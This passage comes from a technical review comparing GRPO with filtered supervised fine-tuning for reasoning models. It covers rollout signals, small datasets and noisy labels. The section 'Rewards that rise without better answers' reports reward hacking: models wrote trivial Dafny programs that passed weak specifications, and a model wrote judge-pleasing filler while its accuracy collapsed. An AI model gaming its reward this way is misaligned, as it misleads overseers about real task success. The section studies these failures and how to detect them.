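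The methods still differ in two main ways. GRPO's gradient for one prompt is $\sigma(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$, so it makes correct rollouts more likely and wrong ones less likely, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses only the term for correct rollouts, $\bar s_+$. GRPO also samples new rollouts at every step, whereas the simplest form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning samples them all from the base model before training starts.

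### A controlled comparison on a hundred prompts

Chaudhry compared the two methods on the synthetic counting problems described earlier, training Qwen3-4B-Base with LoRA. For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the base model generated 192 rollouts per prompt and was then trained with SFT for several passes over the correct ones. For 100 prompts, that is 19,200 rollouts, the same number GRPO generated.

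There were three sets of training prompts. The easy set had 100 problems that the base model solved in at least six of eight attempts. The mixed set had 100 problems, split about evenly between easy, medium and hard. The curated set kept the 73 mixed problems that the base model solved in one to seven of eight attempts. The table gives accuracy on 300 new problems, averaged over three training runs. The base model scored 67.3%.

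| Training prompts | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 points |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 points |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points |

GRPO did better even though rejection-sampling fine-tuning got more tuning, with 27 trial runs, nine for each prompt set, and another 100 labelled problems to choose among them. GRPO ran with a single recipe from an earlier study by Bauer and colleagues. Computing time doesn't explain the result either. On the mixed prompts, GRPO's three runs took 27.1 GPU-hours and those of rejection-sampling fine-tuning took 7.0, not counting its tuning or initial sampling. But on the easy prompts, GRPO did better with less training time, 15.5 hours against 21.3.

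Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. The base model solved 29.0% of the hard test problems, the GRPO models between 40.7% and 58.0%, and the rejection-sampling models between 23.3% and 29.7%.

Chaudhry registered the hypotheses before training, including the prediction that GRPO would do better on the curated prompts. The comparisons on easy and mixed prompts came after the test results were known. They are still useful because both methods had the same number of rollouts, whereas on the curated prompts GRPO had 19,200 and the other method had 14,016. GRPO's lead on the easy and mixed prompts was nearly as large as on the curated ones.

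A further experiment tested how much of the gap comes from stale data. It split rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the curated prompts into three rounds and sampled each round's rollouts from the latest version of the model. This raised accuracy from 66.9% to 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap to GRPO. When the models sampled their answers instead of always choosing the likeliest token, the three rounds raised accuracy from 51.2% to 58.5%, against 76.3% for GRPO, again closing about 30% of the gap. The exact share is uncertain because running the same model on a different machine could change its test score by up to 2.3 points. The remaining 70% combines several causes, including failed rollouts, GRPO's more frequent resampling and its higher learning rate.

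The baseline could have been stronger. It kept every correct rollout, so the prompts that the base model solved most often supplied most of the training data. Hard problems made up a third of the mixed set but only 595 of its 7,961 training examples. GRPO sampled eight rollouts each time it used a prompt, whatever the prompt's difficulty. Training the baseline on the same number of correct rollouts from each prompt would be easy and might help most on hard problems, where GRPO gained most.

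GRPO's models more often reached the limit of 4,352 tokens, and answers cut off there counted as wrong. On the test problems, GRPO would still lead by at least 6.0 points if every truncated answer from the method it was compared with had been correct. On a harder set with longer calculations, the limit cut off between 20% and 55% of GRPO's answers, so Chaudhry draws no conclusion from that set. These results come from one model and one family of generated problems. On GSM8K, GRPO's models scored about 93%, but so did a model that Chaudhry rewarded only for stating an answer.

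### Experiments in which filtered SFT nearly matches GRPO

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found almost no gap. They drew prompts from about 860,000 mathematics problems with answer labels. At each iteration, the current model generated four rollouts for each of 1,024 prompts. They also tested a version of rejection-sampling fine-tuning with PPO's probability ratio and clipping, and they tuned every method. The scores are averages over three mathematics benchmarks.

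| Method | Rollouts used | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Correct | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| The same with ratio and clipping | Correct | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Policy gradient with raw rewards of +1 and −1 | All | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | All | 56.3% | 28.4% |

GRPO beat the better version by 0.2 points on Qwen and 0.8 on Llama. Training only on correct rollouts improved the model faster at first, but progress slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. The policy's entropy had fallen quickly by then, so the model was exploring fewer solutions. Raising the upper clipping limit to 0.28, as in *DAPO*, kept entropy higher and improved the later stages of training.

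Xiong and colleagues attribute GRPO's gain over the raw-reward method mainly to how it treats prompts on which every rollout fails. With a reward of −1, all four failures push the model away from what it wrote, and there is no successful rollout to push it toward a better answer. GRPO gives these rollouts advantages of zero. Removing these prompts from the raw-reward method brought the largest improvement in training reward on Llama, and dividing by the standard deviation added little. However, subtracting the group's mean reward also sets these rollouts' advantages to zero, and that change alone didn't improve the reward, which fits the explanation poorly.

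Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim in *RL in Name Only?* that GRPO is itself a form of filtered SFT. When rewards are 1 or 0, there is no KL penalty and no token is at a clipping limit, the objective is a weighted sum of the likelihoods of correct rollouts minus a weighted sum of the likelihoods of wrong ones. They replaced GRPO's weights with equal ones and resampled from the current model throughout training, using training sets of about 7,500 GSM8K problems and 8,000 Countdown problems.

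| Model and task | GRPO | Correct rollouts only | Wrong rollouts only | Both, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 55.9% | 51.7% | 55.3% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.2% | 75.0% | 76.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.7% | 44.0% | 0% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.4% | 53.6% | 0% | 65.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 84.6% | 82.0% | – | 83.5% |
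| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Countdown | 56.0% | 56.9% | – | 54.9% |

The version with equal weights came within two points of GRPO in five of the six cases. But it lowers the probability of wrong rollouts, which SFT never does, so the result mainly shows that GRPO's exact weights matter little. The column for correct rollouts only is the fairer test of SFT, and its results range from 18 points below GRPO to 6 points above it, with both extremes on Countdown.

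### Why fresh rollouts narrow the gap

A short calculation shows how correct rollouts alone could be nearly enough. Write $s$ for $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ and $p$ for the policy's success rate on a prompt. The average of $s$ over rollouts from the current policy is zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Separating the correct rollouts from the wrong ones gives

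$$p\,\mathbb{E}[s\mid\text{correct}]+(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[s\mid\text{wrong}]=0$$

The left-hand term is $\nabla_\theta\,p$, the gradient of the success rate, and therefore

$$-(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[s\mid\text{wrong}]=p\,\mathbb{E}[s\mid\text{correct}]=\nabla_\theta\,p$$

On average, making wrong rollouts less likely changes the model in exactly the same way as making correct ones more likely.

The pencil problem shows where the two approaches still differ. Suppose the model opens with "12 × 7" 60% of the time, with "7 × 10" 30% of the time and with "12 + 7" 10% of the time, and that only "12 + 7" leads to a wrong answer. Treat each opening as a single token. A model converts a score for each token, called a logit, into a probability. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derive how one rollout changes these scores. If the rollout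 contains token $y$ and earns a reward $R$ of +1 or −1, the push on the score of any token $v$ is proportional to

$$R\,\big(\mathbb{1}[v=y]-\pi_\theta(v)\big)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[v=y]$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for all others.

| Rollout | Push on "12 × 7" | Push on "7 × 10" | Push on "12 + 7" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, opens with "12 × 7" | +0.40 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Correct, opens with "7 × 10" | −0.60 | +0.70 | −0.10 |
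| Wrong, opens with "12 + 7" | +0.60 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| Average effect of using only correct rollouts | +0.06 | +0.03 | −0.09 |
| Average effect of using only wrong rollouts | +0.06 | +0.03 | −0.09 |

The average updates agree, but individual updates differ a great deal. Each correct rollout lowers the probability of the other valid opening, and by more than it lowers the probability of the wrong one. A wrong rollout raises the probabilities of both valid openings, roughly in proportion to their current values. With only a few rollouts, chance can put one valid opening ahead, and the model then samples it more often, which reinforces it further. This probably contributes to the rapid loss of entropy that Xiong and colleagues saw.

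The equality holds only for rollouts from the current policy, which helps reconcile the conflicting results. Xiong and colleagues resampled at every iteration, so their correct rollouts stayed close to what the model was currently generating. Chaudhry's baseline on the mixed prompts was trained for 1,992 updates on rollouts that the base model had generated before training. Those rollouts can't reflect mistakes or solutions that emerged during training.

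The number of prompts may also matter. At 1,024 prompts per iteration, a pool of 860,000 lasts for about 840 iterations before any prompt repeats, so the model has little opportunity to memorise particular solutions. Chaudhry's baseline made four passes over an average of about 84 correct rollouts per prompt, counting only prompts in the mixed set that had at least one. Chaudhry did not test a version of the baseline that resampled at every step on the same hundred prompts, which would show how much of GRPO's lead comes from its objective.

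### What failed rollouts add

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 MATH problems, with eight rollouts per prompt, to separate the effects of correct and wrong rollouts. One run used only the correct rollouts and another used only the wrong ones. A third used both but multiplied the reward for correct rollouts by 0.1. The table gives pass@1 (the accuracy of a single attempt) and pass@256.

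| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 41.0% | 100% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Correct rollouts only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 62.6% | 92.5% |
| Wrong rollouts only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 60.9% | 100% |
| Both, correct rewards × 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% | 62.0% | 97.5% |

The model trained only on wrong rollouts came within a point of GRPO's pass@1 and lost none of the base model's pass@256. Training only on correct rollouts cut pass@256 by 5.7 points on MATH. Entropy stayed near the base model's level with only wrong rollouts and fell sharply with only correct ones, with GRPO's entropy between the two.

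Zhu and colleagues explain that learning from failures moves probability towards answers the model was already likely to give, so it works only if those answers are good. Qwen2.5-Math is a favourable case. In Samineni and colleagues' study, the base models solved almost no Countdown problems, and training on wrong rollouts alone left accuracy at zero. *AGPO* (2026) also warns about weak starting models and adds that learning only from failures improves single-attempt accuracy slowly. The dependence on the starting model could also explain why prompts with no correct rollout harmed Llama in Xiong and colleagues' experiments.

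*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that a model learns more from near misses than from randomly chosen wrong answers. Its own method trains a second model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, and the main model then learns from them. For the pencil problem, a solution that doesn't subtract the 5 pencils would be more useful than one that stops after the first line.

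A supervised loss can use failures too. *NFT* (2025), short for negative-aware fine-tuning, starts from the fact that the policy that wrote the rollouts is a mixture of its correct and wrong responses:

$$\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)=p\,\pi^+(y\mid x)+(1-p)\,\pi^-(y\mid x)$$

Since $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $p$ are known, a model of the correct responses, $\pi^+$, also determines the distribution of wrong ones, $\pi^-$. The trainer can therefore fit both correct and wrong rollouts by maximum likelihood while adjusting only $\pi^+$. This removes the sharpest distinction between SFT and GRPO. Both methods still need a verifier and new rollouts as the model changes.

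### Does filtering by difficulty explain the advantage?

GRPO also selects its training prompts, since it learns nothing from a prompt whose rollouts all succeed or all fail. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* attributes reinforcement learning's advantage on unfamiliar data to this selection. The study classified 10,000 labelled images as easy if all eight of a vision-language model's answers were correct, hard if none were, and medium otherwise. It did the same for 10,000 examples of locating an object in an image.

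SFT on hard images alone raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on familiar photographs by 7.1 points but lowered it on artistic pictures of the same objects by 14.1. SFT on medium-difficulty images raised accuracy by 7.3 points on the photographs and 1.4 on the artistic pictures. Hard images made up only 13.5% of the full set, but they produced much larger gradients, so a few of them could dominate an SFT run.

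The next table compares SFT on filtered data with GRPO on all the data. The scores are averages over four test sets that differ from the training data.

| Model | SFT, all data | GRPO, all data | SFT, medium only | SFT, easy and medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 56.5% | 58.3% | 59.0% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.6% | 59.5% | 60.4% | 61.1% |

The paper gives 62.1% for the last entry, but the four scores used to calculate it average 61.1%. Removing the hard examples was enough for SFT to overtake GRPO, and SFT took a third to a fifth of the training time, including the time spent sorting the data. But on familiar photographs, SFT on all the data remained the best method.

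Filtering explains less about rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which already excludes prompts the model never solves. Chaudhry had predicted that the curated prompts would close most of this baseline's gap to GRPO. Instead, the baseline scored 2.7 points lower with the curated prompts than with the full mixed set, while GRPO's accuracy fell by only one point. The baseline may have lost accuracy because a prompt with no success in eight attempts can still have several in 192. Of the 100 mixed prompts, 95 produced at least one correct rollout, so curation discarded some rare solutions to hard problems.

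The term "hard example" also has different meanings in the two studies. In the vision study, it is a correct label that the model never produced in eight attempts and that SFT makes the model imitate. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, it is a solution the model wrote itself. A team with a hundred expert labels could try removing the ones its model never gets right, unless those are the cases the team most needs the model to learn. In a separate test on 6,400 visual reasoning problems, rejection-sampling fine-tuning was within about half a point of GRPO, and SFT on a stronger model's solutions beat both.

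### New ability or greater reliability?

Chaudhry's GRPO models became more accurate without solving more problems when given 64 attempts at each. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is generally true of current RLVR. It compares base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva Math, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each.

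Training can raise a model's average pass@1 while lowering its average pass@256, because pass@$k$ for a problem with success rate $p$ is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose a base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 25.5% to 47.5%, while average pass@256 falls from 96.2% to 50%.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores over hundreds of attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems. The same pattern appeared in programming, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions,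 though the researchers checked this on only two problems.

Six reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results, but SFT on text from a stronger model gave different ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat the base model no matter how many attempts each was allowed. Demonstrations from a capable teacher can therefore add solutions that a model would hardly ever find by itself. Neither GRPO nor rejection-sampling fine-tuning is designed to do this.

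A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls, because the score combines gains and losses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that, during ordinary training, the model became able to solve some problems and lost the ability to solve others. The study then grouped prompts by how many of eight rollouts succeeded and restricted updates to one group at a time. Updates from the group with the fewest successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Updates from groups with more successes could lower it, which suggests that the harm comes from continuing to train on problems the model already solves. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting which problems the base model could solve but the trained model could not, as well as the final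 score.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that greater reliability can itself become a new ability. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, the whole solution is correct with probability $0.6^{20}$, or about 0.004%. Even 256 attempts would include a correct solution less than 1% of the time. If the model gets each step right 90% of the time, the probability rises to 12%, and a few dozen attempts will almost certainly include a correct solution. Training on shorter problems could produce this improvement without teaching the model any new steps. Real steps are not independent or equally difficult, so the calculation shows only that such a jump is possible.

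Evidence from inside the models favours the reliability account, at least for arithmetic. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR changed the probabilities of a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the dispute, concludes that the outcome depends on the starting model. Reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve, but it may produce new behaviour on problems just beyond that range.

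Chaudhry's experiment cannot settle the question, because the base model had almost no room to improve on pass@64. The rise in single-attempt accuracy matters more for a team that will use one answer per question. Losing rare solutions does more harm in work such as programming, where a team can generate hundreds of candidates and run tests to find one that works.

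## How does GRPO fail when prompts are few?

GRPO can learn from a prompt only while some of its rollouts succeed and others fail. A small dataset may contain few such prompts, and fewer remain as the model learns to solve them consistently. Training also repeats each prompt dozens of times, so an error in its label or verifier can affect many updates.

### Groups without a signal

Suppose the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$ and writes $G$ independent rollouts. All of them succeed with probability $p^G$, and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. Either way, the result is a zero-signal group, in which every advantage is zero. The probability that a group carries a signal is therefore

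$$S = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 2% or 98% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 5% or 95% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 81% | over 99% |
| 25% or 75% | 90% | 99% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) calculate the success rate below which most groups carry no signal. This threshold is 15.9% with four rollouts, 8.3% with eight and 4.2% with sixteen. The formula is symmetric, so with eight rollouts most groups also carry no signal above 91.7%.

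A dataset's average success rate can be 50% even when no group provides a signal, because the model may always solve half the prompts and never solve the other half. Applying the formula to the average gives the correct share of useful groups only if all prompts are equally difficult, and otherwise overestimates it.

The next table shows the expected number of useful groups in one pass through a hypothetical set of 100 prompts at different stages of training. Each prompt gets eight rollouts.

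| Prompts | Success rate early on | Useful groups | Success rate later | Useful groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 easy | 95% | 10.1 | 99.5% | 1.2 |
| 30 medium, learned | 50% | 29.8 | 98% | 4.5 |
| 10 medium, lost | 50% | 9.9 | 2% | 1.5 |
| 30 hard | 2% | 4.5 | 0.5% | 1.2 |
| All 100 | 49% | 54 | 60% | 8 |

The usable dataset has shrunk from 54 prompts to 8, although the run looks healthy because the average success rate has risen from 49% to 60%. The model now solves most prompts every time, and it never solves some of the hard ones because it samples rare approaches less and less often, which entropy collapse makes worse. Hard prompts can also become usable as the model improves. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) describes the typical path of a prompt as unsolved, then mixed, then solved. A large dataset keeps supplying new mixed prompts during training, but a dataset of a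 hundred may soon run out.

Zero-signal groups are common even with plenty of data. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a run on MATH with eight rollouts per prompt in which 58.8% of 16,882 training steps produced them, rising from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. In *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the share rose from about 40% to 69% during training of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 mathematics problems. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) confirmed that the KL penalty dominates the update on prompts that produce these groups, using 190 MATH problems that a small Qwen model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts.

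*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a GRPO run on 30 prompts in which the model learned nothing. With eight prompts per step for 300 steps, each prompt came up about 80 times. Many had probably stopped being useful early, because a model under a safety instruction can refuse a harmful request in all eight samples and earn full reward each time, which leaves GRPO no difference in reward to learn from. The model did learn when the researchers enlarged the set to 1,000 prompts. They didn't report what share of groups had identical rewards, so their explanation is plausible but unmeasured.

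A practitioner would see the training reward level off, but a flat reward can have other causes, so it is better to log the share of groups in which every rollout gets the same reward, counting all-correct and all-wrong groups separately. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct rollout and relative test performance. That doesn't prove that these problems hold a model back, since a weaker model also fails more of them.

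Unlike GRPO, SFT on demonstrations still gets a gradient from problems the model always or never solves, and the gradient is usually large for those it never solves. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, like GRPO, learns nothing from a prompt without a correct rollout, but it can keep training on prompts the model always solves, which GRPO can't.

### What the remedies cost

The best-known remedy is dynamic sampling, which *DAPO* introduced. The trainer samples more prompts than it needs, discards the groups that give no training signal, and continues until the batch is full. In DAPO's experiment, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%, a larger gain than any of its other changes produced.

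The trainer still has to generate the groups it throws away. With eight rollouts per group, one useful group costs about 24 rollouts at a success rate of 5% and about 104 at 1%. Another version keeps sampling the same prompt until it has at least one success and one failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the expected number of samples $N$. After the first sample, the trainer waits for the opposite result. The wait for a failure averages $1/(1-p)$ samples and is needed with probability $p$. The wait for a success averages $1/p$ samples and is needed with probability $1-p$. Adding the first sample gives

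$$\mathbb{E}[N] = 1+\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{1-p}{p}$$

This is 3 samples at a success rate of 50%, 20 at 5% and 100 at 1%. The same paper warns that published training curves usually count only the steps in which the model learned, though there may be five times as many sampling steps.

DAPO had 17,000 problems to draw from, so it could replace a discarded prompt with a fresh one. In the hypothetical dataset above, filling a batch of 32 useful groups late in training would take nearly four passes over all 100 prompts, or about 3,000 rollouts. The batch would also repeat the same few prompts, which may encourage the model to memorise them. Dynamic sampling doesn't always help on larger datasets either. In *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), plain GRPO outperformed GRPO with dynamic sampling on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

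Other methods try to avoid wasting rollouts. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) predicts each prompt's difficulty before sampling. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* generates a few pilot rollouts and gives the remaining rollouts only to prompts with mixed results. Difficulty is easier to estimate with a small dataset, because each prompt returns every few steps and its last few groups already show how difficult it is. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) stores correct responses and puts one into a group when every new rollout fails. This restores a signal on prompts the model once solved, but it means training on text from an older policy. *Prompts Live on an Arc* points out that all such selection also changes the objective, because it changes which prompts the model learns most from.

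Larger groups help less than they appear to in the table. At a success rate of 1%, going from 8 rollouts to 64 raises the chance of a signal from 8% to 47%, about six times the chance for eight times the computing time. Visiting a prompt eight times with eight rollouts each gives the same 47% chance of at least one success. Training on a small dataset already visits each prompt many times, so larger groups add little beyond what longer training would. Aphale and Liu also show that the threshold falls only in proportion to $1/G$, so a policy far below it needs a very large group.

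One study ran SFT on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B for between 1 and 5.8 passes over 5,000 programming problems, then ran GRPO on about 1,100 others. The longest SFT run gave the best single-attempt score before GRPO, 18.7% against 15.1% for the shortest, but the worst peak pass@10 during GRPO, 48.1% against 80.6%. In one GRPO run from the longest-trained checkpoint, single-attempt accuracy fell to 2.0% by step 200. At that accuracy, about 85% of groups produce no gradient. This may explain why the model never fully recovered, but not why its accuracy fell, since a model doesn't change without a gradient. A DeepSeek model with a starting accuracy above 35% improved during GRPO from every SFT checkpoint. Teams using SFT to prepare a model for GRPO should therefore keep the SFT short and not simply pick the most accurate checkpoint.

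Another remedy is partial credit, which gives different rewards to rollouts that all fail. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so if one rollout earns 0.1 and the other seven earn zero, the first gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get. Partial credit is therefore safe only if the behaviour that earns it leads towards a solution.

### A hundred easy problems or a hundred mixed ones

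In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) tested the last common remedy, mixing easy and hard prompts. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and LoRA on three kinds of generated problem: counting, graph and spatial. Chaudhry later used the same kind of counting problem. In the graph problems, the model has to find, for example, the largest set of nodes with no edges between them. In the spatial problems, it has to work out where particles are after they move and turn on a grid.

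A problem counted as easy if at least 67% of ten language models solved it and hard if no more than 33% did. Training sets of 100, 200 and 500 problems were either all easy or split about evenly between easy, medium and hard. Training ran for 300 steps on counting and graph problems and 1,000 on spatial problems, whatever the size of the set. The table gives accuracy on unseen problems of all difficulties.

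| Training set | Untrained | 100 problems | 200 problems | 500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, easy | 31.3% | 21.9% | 40.0% | 44.2% |
| Counting, mixed | 31.3% | 44.2% | 43.4% | 35.5% |
| Graph, easy | 29.4% | 33.3% | 32.9% | 36.5% |
| Graph, mixed | 29.4% | 29.1% | 32.7% | 34.0% |
| Spatial, easy | 26.1% | 49.9% | 56.7% | 53.1% |
| Spatial, mixed | 26.1% | 56.6% | 54.3% | 55.7% |

Training on 100 easy counting problems left the model worse than before. Its reward on held-out easy problems peaked at 0.89 at step 150, then fell to 0.59 by step 300. Over the same period, the gradient spiked to more than 850 times its normal size. The model still used the right format, but more of its answers were wrong. The run with 100 mixed problems stayed stable and ended 22 points higher on the test.

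Bauer and colleagues suggest that training needs a minimum amount of variety, which can come from either more problems or more levels of difficulty. Their reward may also have contributed, though nobody has tested this. It gave up to 0.1 for a well-formatted answer and deducted 0.1 for each reasoning step after the fifth. When all eight rollouts are correct, their rewards differ only by these small amounts, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the differences. If seven rollouts earn 1.1 and one earns 1.0 for taking an extra step, that one gets an advantage of −2.65. This would happen often on easy problems, and the model would be learning to write fewer steps instead of getting more answers right.

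The collapse does not always happen. Chaudhry used the same recipe with a related Qwen model and a longer token limit, and training on 100 easy problems improved the model. The gap between easy and mixed problems was 4.5 points instead of 22. Bauer and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the collapse may have been partly due to chance. Instead of repeating runs, they rely on similar trends across their 18 settings.

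The paper also describes mixed problems as up to five times as sample-efficient, because training on 100 mixed counting problems matched training on 500 easy ones. The test set was also mixed, which favours training on a mixed set. The spatial results also favour mixed problems, but less clearly. With 200 test problems, the sampling error is about 3.5 percentage points, as large as the gap between 100 mixed problems and 500 easy ones. The paper's text gives somewhat higher accuracies for the mixed counting models (50.0%, 50.5% and 40.0%) than its table does, without explaining the difference.

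More training data sometimes lowered accuracy. With mixed counting problems, accuracy fell from 44.2% when training on 100 problems to 35.5% when training on 500. Training ran for 300 steps with a batch size of eight, so each problem came up 24 times in the set of 100 but only about five times in the set of 500. Reward on held-out problems was still rising when the mixed runs ended, so the larger sets probably needed longer training.

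GRPO failed on graph problems for another reason. The model often reached its 2,048-token limit before giving an answer that the verifier could read. Such failures accounted for 59% to 65% of responses with easy training sets and 67% to 73% with mixed ones, whose graphs were larger. The reward penalised these responses, so it was often negative throughout training. Mixing in harder problems helps only if the model has enough tokens to solve them, and here 100 mixed problems brought no improvement.

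The study didn't include SFT. Ordinary SFT on 100 easy solutions might also transfer poorly to hard problems, but it wouldn't divide small differences in reward by a tiny standard deviation, as GRPO does. Signs of the collapse appeared in the gradient's size and the accuracy on held-out problems well before the GRPO run ended.

### Rewards that rise without better answers

A verifier may accept responses that don't do the task. In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny. Each Dafny program comes with a formal specification of what it must do, and software tries to prove that the code meets it. The proof checker is as strict as any verifier in use, but it can only check the code against the specification it receives.

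The first run trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 tasks. A program earned 1.0 if the checker proved it correct and 0.1 if it only compiled. Average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581, but Tan read some of the programs and found that they earned reward without solving the task. One specification required only that the result not be negative, and the model returned zero. Another included a helper function that calculated the answer, and the model called it. Programs had also become short and hardly changed between checkpoints.

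Tan then had a language model screen a larger collection for specifications that were faithful, revealed little of the solution and were not trivial. This left 1,149 of 2,334 tasks, 919 of them for training. With these tasks, held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097 by the end of training. The reward was now a better measure of success but much rarer. Even if all of the initial 0.003 came from proved programs, at most about 2% of groups of eight would contain one. Most of the early signal must therefore have come from programs that only compiled, and Tan reports that this partial credit encouraged templates that compile but prove nothing.

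In a third run, a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could revise a failed program up to three times after reading the checker's error messages. The share of held-out tasks solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. Most of the progress was still in getting programs to compile. The share of attempts that compiled rose from about 5% to 67%, while the share that the checker proved correct rose from 1–2% to about 10%. The model also learned little about repairing failed programs. Of the 90 successful held-out attempts that Tan logged, 87 needed no revision. In 52.5% of the logged training episodes that began with a failure, the model's edits later shrank to empty or nearly empty ones.

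Grading the reasoning instead of the final answer can fail more severely. *PAPO* used a language model to score each solution's reasoning as 0, 0.5 or 1. With this score as the only reward, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, first rose to 44.0%. From step 300 its responses grew much longer. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps while the reward climbed to its maximum of 1.0. Qwen2.5-7B had learned to write filler, unrelated to the question, that the scoring model rated highly.

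Multiplying the judge's score by a correctness check prevented the collapse but barely improved accuracy, which was 46.7% compared with 46.3% from checking answers alone. Comparing scores only among correct rollouts and adding the result to the usual advantage raised accuracy to 51.3%. This also restores a training signal when all eight answers are correct, which would help with a small dataset. However, the experiment used 20,000 problems, and with a hundred prompts the model would get far more practice at raising the judge's score on each one.

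In all these cases the training reward is high, and so is the held-out reward if the same verifier computes it. To catch the problem, a practitioner has to read rollouts, watch for sudden changes in length and test the model with a check that the training reward doesn't use. SFT on sound human-written solutions avoids this failure because no verifier selects the training examples. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is still vulnerable, since a program that returns zero would pass the filter and become a training example.

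### Wrong answer labels

Suppose someone mislabels the pencil problem as 89 by adding the 5 pencils instead of subtracting them. If one rollout in a group of eight makes the same mistake, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the correct rollouts get −0.38. If no rollout answers 89, the whole group earns zero reward, so the label has no effect.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call these active and inactive wrong labels. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 800 mathematics problems and corrupted some of the labels. The model averaged 24.8% on six benchmarks before training.

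| Share of wrong labels | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

When 90% of the labels were inactive, only 80 correct labels remained, yet the model still gained 11 points, some of which may come from learning the answer format. With 90% active labels, it scored lower than it had before training. Wang and colleagues saw the same contrast in their one-problem runs, where a wrong answer that the model sometimes gave did more harm than one it never gave.

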